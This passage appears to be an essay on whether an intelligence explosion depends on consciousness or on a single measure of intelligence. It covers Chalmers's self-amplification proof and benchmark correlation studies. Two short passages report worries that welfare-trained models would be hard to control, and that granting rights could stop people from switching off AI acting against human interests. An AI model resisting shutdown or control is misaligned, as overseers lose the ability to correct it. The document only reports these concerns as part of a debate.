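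Observers can also infer a goal from behaviour. MIRI treats Deep Blue's "goals" as shorthand for the outcomes it tends to produce, and would drop the word if anyone objected. The shorthand is useful for prediction. Suppose a program reaches checkmate from hundreds of different positions, against opponents trying to stop it. An observer who assumes it is aiming for checkmate can predict how its next game will end, even without being able to predict any of its moves.

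A well-known difficulty with this method is that observers can't infer a single desire from a single action, because what a person does depends on many beliefs and desires at once. Block recounts an argument by the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach about someone who wants an ice cream cone. That person will take one offered to them only if they believe it is ice cream, and not axle grease offered as a joke. They may also refuse it to avoid owing anyone a favour.

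The same problem affects machines. A program that keeps losing at chess may be a bad player that is trying to win or a good player that is trying to lose. If observers can choose the goal after seeing the result, they can count anything as a success, even a stone staying where it is. They can avoid this by inferring the goal from some games and testing it in others. For example, they could match the program against an opponent that is also trying to lose. A program that is merely bad at chess would win some of these games by accident, but one that is good at losing would keep losing.

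The easiest way to forecast an intelligence explosion is to set the machine's goal in advance. Forecasters can ask whether a machine told to design a more capable AI system produces one, and they can answer without using any word for a mental state. Predicting what the machine will do when nobody has given it a task is harder and may require knowing more about how it works. Even then, forecasters need to know what steers its behaviour, which they can study without first deciding whether it feels anything.

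### Shared forecasts, different views of consciousness

People who disagree about whether AI systems could be conscious often expect similar behaviour from them. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and Business Standard reported in October 2026 that the company was banning sustained and needless cruelty towards them. TechSpot reported in December that Suleyman thinks protecting models' welfare is "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

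Anthropic and Suleyman are much closer on what AI will be able to do. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI systems able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In February 2026 Suleyman told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. The predictions differ, and both come from people whose companies sell AI, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. But neither prediction depends on an opinion about consciousness.

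Opinions about consciousness could still affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. If enough people came to believe that AI systems suffer, governments might ban companies from running millions of copies of an AI researcher, or from training new systems by methods that seemed cruel. In Chalmers's terms, such a ban would be a defeater. It could prevent an explosion even if the machines felt nothing, because it would depend only on what people believed.

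## What if general problem-solving requires consciousness?

Forecasters can leave consciousness out of their definition of intelligence and still discover that only conscious systems satisfy it. Similarly, we can define a fast runner as someone who runs 100 metres in under 11 seconds, without referring to lungs, even though nobody without lungs will ever run that fast.

Someone who says that intelligence requires consciousness could mean any of these claims:

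- **Meaning:** consciousness is part of what "intelligence" means, so an unconscious problem-solver isn't intelligent, however well it performs.
- **Cause:** a system without consciousness couldn't solve problems across a wide range of unfamiliar environments.
- **Accompaniment:** consciousness usually goes along with this ability, as it does in people, whether or not it contributes anything.

Consciousness matters to the forecast only if general problem-solving depends on it and nobody can build a conscious machine. Progress would then stop short of AI+. If consciousness merely accompanies the ability, engineers who build the ability may also produce consciousness, whether they want it or not. A dispute over whether the word "intelligence" implies consciousness changes only what people call the machines' work.

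Even if consciousness plays a causal role in how people solve problems, AI might be able to solve them without it. People cool themselves by sweating, and a runner who couldn't sweat would soon have to stop, but dogs cool themselves mostly by panting. Consciousness might likewise be necessary for people only because of how human bodies happen to work. To rule out unconscious AI that can solve problems generally, a critic has to show that no other method of solving them would work.

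### A cause outside physics

Descartes thought that the mind was not physical but acted on the body. If he was right, a computer that copied every neuron in a brain would leave out one of the causes of the person's behaviour. Chalmers treats this as perhaps the most important objection remaining once he has defined intelligence by behaviour. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical, but he sees little evidence for a form in which consciousness acts on the brain. Even if it does affect behaviour, he sees little reason to think its effects would be impossible to emulate. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled, because people know so little about the brain and consciousness.

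His point about emulation is strong. If a nonphysical mind influenced neurons in some regular way, scientists could in principle learn the pattern and engineers could program it. The objection works only if the influence reliably helps people solve problems without following any pattern that a machine could reproduce.

### Penrose's noncomputable physics

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose proposed an influence of this kind within physics. In a summary of his book *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose (1990) argued that a properly intelligent machine would have to be conscious, and that computation could never properly simulate even the outward signs of consciousness. Searle, by contrast, accepted that a computer could simulate a brain and denied only that the simulation would have a mind. Searle's view doesn't affect the forecast, but Penrose's would rule out any version that relies on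 ordinary computers.

Penrose's argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system F is a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving statements about arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G(F), that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F proved G(F), it would have proved a falsehood. So if F proves only truths, it can't prove G(F), and G(F) is true. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G(F) is true, although F can't prove it. Penrose concluded that no program reproduces what mathematicians do, and that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate. He expected to find them where quantum physics meets the physics of everyday objects.

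Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replied that the mathematician can see that G(F) is true only by knowing that F proves nothing false. That may be easy to know when F is a simple list of axioms. But if F were a program that reproduced a whole human brain, nobody could tell by inspecting it whether it ever reached a false conclusion. A person could therefore be equivalent to such a program and, like the program, be unable to establish its Gödel statement.

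Penrose had a subtler argument in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. Suppose I know that I am equivalent to program F and that my reasoning never leads to falsehoods. Then I know that F is still reliable when this knowledge about myself is added to it. So I can see that a certain Gödel statement is true, even though F with this addition can't prove it. But I am now equivalent to F with this addition, so I have contradicted myself. Penrose blamed the contradiction on the supposition that I am a program.

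Chalmers showed that the contradiction appears without that supposition. Let G be the statement "I do not believe G", and suppose I am certain that I never believe anything false. If I believed G, G would be false, so I conclude that I don't believe G. But that conclusion is G itself, so I now believe G. Anyone who is certain of being reliable reaches the same contradiction, whether they think with neurons, chips or an immaterial soul. Chalmers therefore gives up the certainty and keeps the possibility that people are programs.

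Penrose could still be right about the brain for some other reason. But he didn't rule out a device that used the same physics, though he thought nobody knew how to build one. Chalmers points out that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require AI to run on a conventional computer. So if Penrose were right, an explosion would still be possible, but forecasts based on today's computers would be wrong.

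### Theories that give consciousness a job

Scientists can hold that consciousness is useful without appealing to new physics. In the 1980s, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory. He argued that the brain runs many specialised processes unconsciously and in parallel, such as recognising faces and parsing sentences. These processes compete to put information into a shared workspace, which makes it available to all the others. In Baars's view, this broadcast makes the information conscious. For example, someone can drive a familiar road while thinking about dinner, but if the road is closed, the closure takes over the workspace, and memory, planning and speech can all work on the problem.

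The theory would explain why consciousness seems to matter most when a problem is unfamiliar, the kind of problem the working definition stresses. Blindsight offers some support. Some people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but can locate objects there much better than chance when pressed to guess. They rarely use this information unprompted.

But if broadcasting is what makes consciousness useful for solving problems, engineers can build a machine that broadcasts, with specialised parts that compete to post messages all the other parts can read. The machine would be conscious if consciousness is nothing more than broadcasting, and it would do the same work without consciousness if consciousness is something more. The same reply applies to any theory that describes what consciousness does precisely enough for someone to program it. A critic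 of the forecast therefore has to identify a task that only experience itself can perform.

### Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence

The philosopher David Pearce thinks general problem-solving requires consciousness. When a red ball rolls past, different parts of the brain process its colour, edges and motion, but a person experiences a single moving ball. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) argues that this "binding" lets animals model their surroundings almost instantly, and that losing it can be devastating. People with simultanagnosia can't take in more than one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia can't see motion.

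Pearce suspects that brains bind experiences through quantum coherence, in which many particles share a single quantum state, and that conventional computers can't do this. He acknowledges that this isn't a mainstream view. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that the warmth and noise of the brain would destroy such a state within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A neuron at its top speed fires about every 5 milliseconds, an interval 50 billion times longer. Pearce proposes that the brain runs through a rapid sequence of these states, but he still has to explain how such brief states could do useful computing.

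He lists six abilities that a "full-spectrum" superintelligence would need:

1. binding experiences into a real-time model of the world
2. having a unified self
3. understanding other minds
4. telling the important from the trivial
5. solving problems in many states of consciousness, including dreams
6. the mathematical, linguistic and rule-following reasoning that IQ tests measure

Pearce grants that faster digital computers will clearly accelerate the sixth, which he considers indispensable to mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences. He is much less sure about the other five.

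Some items on the list mix the claim about cause with the claim about meaning. When the blog Qualia Computing reprinted the list, a reader objected that DeepDream, a Google program that turns photographs into hallucinatory images, already had the fifth ability. The blog's author replied that the program produces such effects but can't bind experiences, so it can't exercise the ability in any meaningful way. If only having the experience counts, an unconscious machine fails by definition, and we can't infer from its failure that there is anything it can't produce.

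Understanding other minds is a better test of the causal claim. Pearce argues that a machine couldn't predict people by simulating their atoms, because the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. He thinks it would need to understand their experiences, which an unconscious machine can't do from the inside. He accepts that statistics can predict that Fred will walk to the bus stop again today, but he doubts that they can predict enough of what people do. He underestimates how much a system can learn from what people say. Someone born blind can learn that orange looks more like red than like green, and use this to predict which two shirts a sighted friend will confuse.

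Pearce also argues that a system with only the sixth ability has no conception of a self to improve. That might matter if the forecast required a machine to reflect on itself, but the loop requires only a machine that can design a better AI system. The machine can treat that design as an engineering problem like any other.

Pearce now concedes much of what the forecast requires. He writes in *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology* (2026) that people are creating "alien intelligences, and soon quasi-superintelligences, but not alien minds". He also asks his audience to believe his account of binding only if an experiment finds a perfect match between the structure of experience and the underlying physics.

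### Can intelligence and consciousness come apart?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, adopts Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and treats consciousness as a separate property. An ant that learns its way home across a desert arguably behaves intelligently, whether or not being an ant feels like anything. Seth grants that the two properties don't seem independent in practice, and that consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. Some forms of consciousness may also require intelligence. To feel regret rather than just disappointment, an animal probably has to be able to compare the results of different choices. But Seth thinks that neither logic nor the laws of nature requires intelligence and consciousness to occur together.

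In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth suggests that people expect intelligence and consciousness to go together everywhere because they generalize from themselves. They know that they are conscious and think that they are intelligent. Seth knows of nobody who has called AlphaFold conscious. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and its inner workings are rather similar to those of the chatbots that people do suspect of having feelings. The chatbots use language, which people associate with having a mind.

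Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. Some neurons, for example, apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a silicon replacement without a metabolism couldn't do exactly what they do. This casts doubt on copying a brain neuron by neuron, one of Chalmers's routes to AI. Engineers might still reach the same performance with a different design.

David Gamez (2021) argues in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* that no law of nature links intelligence and consciousness. He reasons that engineers can build systems with very different architectures that score equally well on objective tests, and that these systems are unlikely to have the same consciousness. This is plausible, but nobody can check whether their consciousness differs without a way to measure it. Even if it does differ, both systems could still need some kind of consciousness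 to solve problems.

Gamez says that a systematic study needs accurate measures of both intelligence and consciousness. With these, researchers could look for a highly intelligent system with no consciousness, and a single example would refute the causal claim. They would also have to keep the measures separate. If an intelligence test gave points for being conscious, high scorers would tend to be conscious, and the result would not show whether consciousness had helped.

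### What performance can reveal

Forecasters don't need Gamez's measure of consciousness because, as Legg and Hutter argue, any property that affects performance already affects the score. Suppose only a conscious researcher could tell when to abandon a failing idea. Unconscious machines would then spend months on hopeless projects, and forecasters would see progress stall even if they didn't know why.

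However, they might see it too late. If machines improve steadily at tasks that don't need consciousness, nobody can tell from that trend whether the next task needs it. So if general problem-solving does require consciousness, measuring performance protects the definition better than it protects the forecast.

Legg and Hutter describe a discovery that would support the causal claim. If someone proved that no feasible machine could exceed a certain level of universal intelligence, and people turned out to exceed it, then people would have to contain something incomputable that improved their performance. Legg and Hutter suggest that this might be consciousness. They knew of no such limit, and nobody can calculate a person's universal intelligence. Even with this result, researchers would have to show that the incomputable element was consciousness and not some unconscious process.

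### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Recent evidence suggests that general problem-solving does not require consciousness. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

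A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written programs had checked the logic. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He also began a guide for human readers, but by 22 November the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. The machine checks had established that the proof was correct before he had finished explaining why.

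Someone who thinks that such work requires consciousness must therefore either accept that an unconscious system can do it or conclude that Claude is conscious. If Claude is conscious, engineers have built a conscious system without first explaining consciousness. In both cases, the need for consciousness did not stop machines from reaching this level.

A critic might answer that people supplied the consciousness. Alpöge guided the approach until, in words quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude had also learned from text that conscious people wrote. But unlike the pun in Block's machine, this proof wasn't already written down for Claude to find. The objection is more serious for the future, because if AI systems always need conscious people to direct them, an intelligence explosion can't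 go faster than people can give directions.

Penrose's argument from Gödel also isn't strictly refuted, because it concerns truths that a given formal system can't prove at all. In principle, a computer with no insight could find any proof in Lean by listing all possible proofs in order of length and checking each one. But no computer could use this method to reach a proof anywhere near this long. Claude, running on ordinary computers, helped to find one, so whatever mathematicians can do beyond computation seems unnecessary even for some of the hardest problems in their field.

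### Which abilities remain untested

The proof is much weaker evidence against Pearce. He had criticised Penrose for concentrating on higher mathematics, which Pearce regards as a late addition to much older abilities. The proof tests only the sixth item on Pearce's list. It doesn't show that an unconscious machine can act quickly in unfamiliar physical surroundings or work out what a particular person intends. Driverless cars do some of both in traffic, but they face a much narrower range of situations than a person can handle. Pearce advised agnosticism about whether robots would ever match people at these things in most open-ended settings.

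The most important gap for an intelligence explosion is the ability to tell the important from the trivial. A proof of a famous conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis doesn't test this ability, because mathematicians had decided that the conjecture mattered long before Claude existed. An AI researcher often has to choose which of a hundred ideas deserves a month of computing time. It isn't obvious that this choice requires conscious experience, especially since later results show whether it was a good one.

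Pearce's case is strongest for the study of consciousness itself. A system that had never had an experience might be able to repeat everything people say about pain without knowing what they mean, but it could still design its successor.

### Suffering and value

Leaving consciousness out of the definition makes the forecast easier to test, but the forecast can come true and we still won't know whether the machines suffer. Seth points out that if AI systems are conscious, they have moral status and may be able to suffer. They might also deserve rights, and he warns that people who granted them rights might be unable to turn them off, even if the systems acted against human interests.

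The rewards that engineers use in training don't show whether a system feels anything. Gamez notes that, for a computer, increasing a variable called "reward" is no different from increasing one called "punishment". Suppose a program plays 100 rounds and gets 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If its designers change these numbers to 0 and −1, every strategy's total falls by 100, so the best strategy stays the same. The program's behaviour therefore can't show whether success is a pleasure, a relief from pain or nothing at all. An intelligence explosion might involve millions of copies of such a system. None of them could suffer if Pearce is right about digital computers, but if he is wrong, the amount of suffering could be enormous.

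The definition also leaves open whether the outcome would be good for people. Chalmers thought that an intelligence explosion could cure every known disease and end poverty, but could also end the human race. He argued that to decide whether it would be good or bad, we need to consider how intelligence relates to value. He also found it more plausible that an explosion would increase the capacity to do science than the capacity to be happy.

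Machines could make the same discoveries and people could live equally well in two possible futures, but the machines might enjoy their existence in one and be miserable in the other. Any forecast based on performance would be the same for both, so choosing between them would require the measure of consciousness that Gamez says we need.

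## Does the argument need a single quantity called intelligence?

Many forecasts treat intelligence as one quantity that can rise from the human level to many times that level. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that such a quantity exists. Their definition of general intelligence is very close to the working definition, since they consider a system more generally intelligent if it can use information to achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. But they argue that reducing this ability to a single number requires arbitrary choices.

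To measure intelligence as a single quantity, someone would have to list the kinds of task that count, weight each one, score a system on all of them and combine the scores. One such method might give a machine an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there will always be another method that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

Suppose machine A scores 90 out of 100 for programming and 40 for planning physical actions, while machine B scores 60 for both. A wins by 75 to 60 if programming counts for 70% of the total, but B wins by 60 to 55 if programming counts for 30%, even though neither machine's abilities have changed.

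Forecasters who draw an exponential curve of intelligence need a scale to measure it on, because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, intelligence can't grow exponentially without one. They don't argue that machines can't become extremely capable, but they expect AI to be "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others, with occasional errors that hardly any person would make. People's abilities are uneven too. We fall for optical illusions and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

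We don't need a single scale to compare two systems if one is better at every task, because it ranks higher however we weight the tasks. Good's ultraintelligent machine would outrank us in this way, since it surpasses people at all intellectual activities. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI systems have a different architecture from ours. A machine could then be much better than we are at designing AI without ever meeting Good's definition, and a forecaster needs an argument that covers such a machine.

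### The explosion without intelligence

In 2010, Chalmers offered a version of the argument that does not rely on intelligence, under the heading "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He replaced intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity people care about, such as the ability to do science, and it rises when G rises far enough. Good's argument uses intelligence as both G and H.

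Chalmers uses G(x), a positive number, for how much of the capacity system x has. G′(x) is the highest G among the systems that x can create. If a programmer with a G of 100 can create systems with a G of up to 110, the programmer's G′ is 110.

He then defines two ways in which one quantity can follow another. G strictly tracks a quantity P if a system with more G always has more P, by at least the same ratio:

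P(a) ÷ P(b) ≥ G(a) ÷ G(b), whenever G(a) > G(b)

Loose tracking requires much less. G loosely tracks P if, for any level of P, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of P. P may rise slowly or in jumps.

G is self-amplifying relative to us if we can create a system with more G than we have, and if G strictly tracks G′ in every system downstream from us. A system is downstream from us if it was created through a chain that starts with us and in which G rises at each step. If a system with a G of 100 can create one with 110, strict tracking requires the system with 110 to be able to create one with at least 121. If it could create only one with 115, G would still rise, but with diminishing returns, and the proof below would not apply.

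The argument has two premises:

1. G is self-amplifying relative to us.
2. G loosely tracks H in systems downstream from us.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose G and H far exceed human levels.

### The proof, line by line

The numbers in brackets assume that our G is 100 and that the first AI system we create improves on it by 10%.

1. Let AI₀ be us. By the first premise, G′(AI₀) > G(AI₀), so we can create a system, AI₁, with more G than we have. (G rises from 100 to 110.)
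2. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁) ÷ G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. (δ is 1.1.)
3. G strictly tracks G′, and AI₁ has δ times as much G as we do. Therefore G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).
4. We created AI₁, so our G′ is at least G(AI₁). Chalmers leaves this step unstated. Combining it with line 3 gives G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G(AI₁), so AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, with at least δ times its own G. (AI₂ has at least 121.)
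5. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and each later system, so G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀).
6. Because δ is greater than 1, δⁿ eventually passes any number. If every system does what it is capable of, G therefore reaches any level we choose.
7. By the second premise, for any level of H there is a level of G that guarantees more than that. By line 6, some system in the series reaches that level of G, so H also passes any level we choose.

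The proof is valid, so the difficulty lies entirely in its premises. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley showed Chalmers this with a parallel argument about a "superteacher", someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers answered that we may not be able to teach anyone to be a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better. The limits of the human brain might also bring diminishing returns, although AI designers, unlike teachers, can give the pupil a bigger brain.

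No individual programmer could build a modern AI system, so AI₀, or "us", has to mean a company or even the whole industry, including its computers. AI₁ must then be better than that whole organisation, not just its best employee, at whatever G measures.

### Programming and science

Chalmers suggests programming ability as a possible G and some specific kind of reasoning as H. H could be scientific reasoning, for example. If each generation of AI is 10% better at programming than the last, a hundredfold increase in programming ability takes 49 generations (1.1⁴⁸ ≈ 97 and 1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107).

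Scientific reasoning may improve more slowly than programming ability. If a hundredfold increase in scientific reasoning requires a thousandfold increase in programming ability, the number of generations needed is log 1,000 ÷ log 1.1, or about 72.5. The explosion in science would then arrive in generation 73, which is 24 generations after the explosion in programming.

The proof doesn't specify how long a generation lasts, so anyone who wants a date has to estimate that separately. 73 generations would take just over 18 years at three months each, or less than a year and a half at a week each.

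An ability that loosely tracks programming ability can still grow very slowly. Suppose scientific reasoning starts at 1 and rises by one unit whenever programming ability grows tenfold. It has no ceiling, so the second premise holds. But reaching 100 would take 99 tenfold increases, or 2,392 generations if each improves programming ability by 10%. Even with a new generation every week, that would take 46 years. A forecaster who expects an explosion in scientific reasoning soon after one in programming ability therefore needs a stronger premise than the one Chalmers uses.

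These calculations also assume that "a hundredfold increase in programming ability" has a definite meaning, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability supports such ratios.

### Weaker premises, and why happiness may not follow

Chalmers shows that the argument still works if the tracking holds for only one suitable type of system, such as a family of architectures whose members can keep creating better members. A machine that is brilliant at programming but hopeless at science is therefore a counterexample only if every feasible line of descent leads to machines like that. The tracking also doesn't have to continue forever. In the example, 73 generations are enough, even if progress stops in the 74th.

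Growth in G may also depend on H. If designing better AI takes scientific insight as well as programming ability, progress in programming ability alone might stall. Chalmers allows for a case in which high levels of both capacities lead to significantly higher levels of each. That seems closer to how AI research works, since researchers need good hypotheses as well as good code.

The most useful change is to require only that G track H′, the capacity to create systems with H, and not H itself. The engineers who built Deep Blue couldn't have beaten Kasparov at chess, but they could build a machine that did. Similarly, a system that excels at programming might do no science itself but still design another system that excels at science.

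Chalmers also noted that the loop could in principle begin with a system far below the human level overall, if it could improve itself or design better successors. He thought people were the clearest example of a system able to start the process, and he wasn't sure any less intelligent system could. But if one can, a "strange" machine with serious weaknesses might start an explosion before anyone would call it generally intelligent.

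There is little reason to expect better designers to be happier. Chalmers finds it somewhat more plausible that they would be better at creating happy systems. Happiness could then rise among their successors or in a side branch, but only if the designers chose to use that ability. A company that sells AI researchers has an obvious reason to make them better at science and a much weaker reason to make them happy.

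### How far this answers the objection

Forecasters who adopt Chalmers's version don't have to decide whether a machine that programs better than anyone but can't fold laundry is more intelligent than a person. They only have to compare its programming with ours, so they don't need the single scale that Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to.

The objection can still apply to programming on a smaller scale, because programming isn't a single ability. It includes writing short functions, finding bugs and planning large systems, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be uneven within domains as well as between them. A forecaster still has to weight these tasks, but people disagree less about which programming tasks matter for building AI than about what counts as intelligence. The forecaster can also try several reasonable weightings and see whether the conclusion changes.

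A narrower G is easier to measure but harder to connect with anything people care about. If G were only the ability to write faster training code, it might explode while science, medicine and politics stayed much the same. Chalmers called this a correlation obstacle. He thought it was an open question how strongly cognitive capacities correlate, but he suspected that enough of them do to make an explosion interesting. His version of the argument therefore relies on an empirical claim about which abilities rise together instead of an assumption about what intelligence is.

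In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Chalmers warned that correlations found in humans might not hold in artificial systems. Researchers can now check this, because many AI models have taken the same tests.

### Do abilities rise together across AI systems?

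Researchers usually begin with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores, called the first component, that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component would account for 100% of the variation if one number could reproduce every score exactly, and only about 10% if ten tests had nothing in common. Factor analysis is a related method that separates what the tests share from what is specific to each.

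Early results conflicted. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors weren't independent, though, as Kearns (2026) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied 591 models and found one strong general factor. They were inclined to call it achievement, since a high score may reflect what a model has learned rather than how well it copes with new problems.

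Three studies from 2026 also found one dominant dimension. They are *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

| Study | Models in the analysis | Tests | Variation on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
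| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |

These percentages come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little. The studies with 156 and 96 models also used the same public leaderboard, and Zhu counted one model at two reasoning settings as two models. Still, the main dimension is at least as dominant in models as in people.

Correlations between different kinds of test matter most for Chalmers's argument, because programming and science are different kinds of work. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how the same models rank on tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. These results give the argument some support, although some pairs of tests had as few as five models in common.

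A single number misses some of the differences between models' abilities. Zhu tried to predict models' scores on tests of professional and multi-step work from their scores on other tests. A plain average of the other scores accounted for about 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for about 81%. The three factors did better than the average with the linear methods that predicted best, but worse with other methods. Zhu also cites a study of 60 models on 44 tests that found eight factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, such results conflict partly because a study can find only the abilities that its tests cover.

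Correlations across existing models cannot establish loose tracking, because it has to hold at levels nobody has reached. Suppose H equals 100 × G ÷ (G + 100). Then H is 50 when G is 100, and about 91 when G is 1,000. Ranking systems by G or by H would give the same order, but H would never reach 100 however high G rose. Scientific reasoning might behave like this if better programs eventually ran out of useful laboratory data.

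### Newer models are better at almost everything

Among children aged six to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. A similar problem arises with AI models, since recent ones outperform older ones on nearly any test.

Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each test's scores. The main component's share then fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten pairs of tests were still positively correlated. When Zhu made a similar adjustment, the main factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall. Both results suggest that models that do better than others of the same age on one test tend to do better on other tests too.

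It isn't obvious that a forecaster should make this adjustment, because Chalmers's premises concern successive generations and the adjustment removes some of the progress between them. But if developers improved programming and science by separate efforts, both scores would rise even if improving one did nothing for the other.

Krakauer also found signs of specialisation. The main component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, but four models are far too few to establish a trend.

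In Krakauer's data, models that scored higher on short programming problems also tended to score higher on graduate-level science questions. After he subtracted the main component, the correlation between the two was −0.68. Part of this negative correlation is arithmetic. The five tests had nearly equal weights in the main component, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above average on one test must be below average on others. If the remainders vary equally, the average correlation between five tests has to be about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The correlation for programming and science is well below that, so there may also be a real difference between models with the same overall score, with some relatively stronger at programming and others at science.

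### One ability, or many that developers improve together?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities. Developers have to work on each one, and do so because customers want models that can do many things. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds.

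Epoch AI found that the main component of its own data accounted for about half of the variation. A second, much smaller component was high for models good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the "Claudiness" of the title. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that focus had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI took this as weak evidence for the contingent world.

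Those data ended in 2025, and the weakness in mathematics did not last. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude. Anthropic might have trained Claude specifically for mathematics, or Claude might have become more capable in general. To tell which, researchers would need to know what the developers worked on as well as how the scores changed.

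Chalmers's second premise is easy to defend in the deep world, where anything that makes a system a better programmer also tends to make it a better scientist. In the contingent world, a forecaster has to rely on H′. Epoch AI expects that developers with the right training data and enough computing power could keep raising every score, but would pay for each improvement. If AI systems can take over the developers' work, they could raise each ability in the same way.

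An explosion of that kind would probably be uneven. Systems could improve quickly at tasks where they can generate and check millions of examples by computer, but would improve more slowly where each example requires a patient, a laboratory or a robot.

### Strong correlations can hide large gaps

Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on a language test and 10%, 15% and 20% on a test of physical planning. The scores correlate perfectly, but the best model fails 80% of the planning test. Factor analysis doesn't reveal this gap, because it compares each model with the average model on the same test. If every model scored zero on some test, there would be no variation to analyse, so the missing ability would not show up.

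Real AI systems seem to follow this pattern. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for each of several systems and found that the systems had broadly the same relative strengths and weaknesses, but at different overall levels. Language, social cognition and factual knowledge were among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and tracking objects that are out of sight were among the weakest.

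One number can therefore rank these systems against each other without placing people on the same scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection is still strong against labels such as AI+, which compare a machine's overall intelligence with a person's. It is weaker against a forecast about programming, because people and machines can attempt the same programming tasks.

The gaps between kinds of work are still large. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, combined results from 30 tests and 745 agents, where an agent is a model together with the software that lets it act. They took the best result that any agent had achieved on each task, then averaged these by type of work:

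| Type of work | Best results, averaged |
|---|---|
| Choosing and calling software functions | 97% |
| Programming | 80% |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 71% |
| Research and reasoning | 68% |
| Professional office work | 57% |

All five had improved since 2024, and programming had improved most, by 63 percentage points. A forecaster would expect roughly this pattern if gains in programming were driving gains in other abilities, but it would also appear if developers had worked hardest on programming.

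The differences in level are harder to interpret because tests vary in difficulty and in how strictly they are marked. On one set of legal tasks, agents passed about 29% of the individual checks but passed every check on only 0.2% of attempts. A forecaster could use either figure to represent "legal ability", and the choice would greatly change how uneven AI appears.

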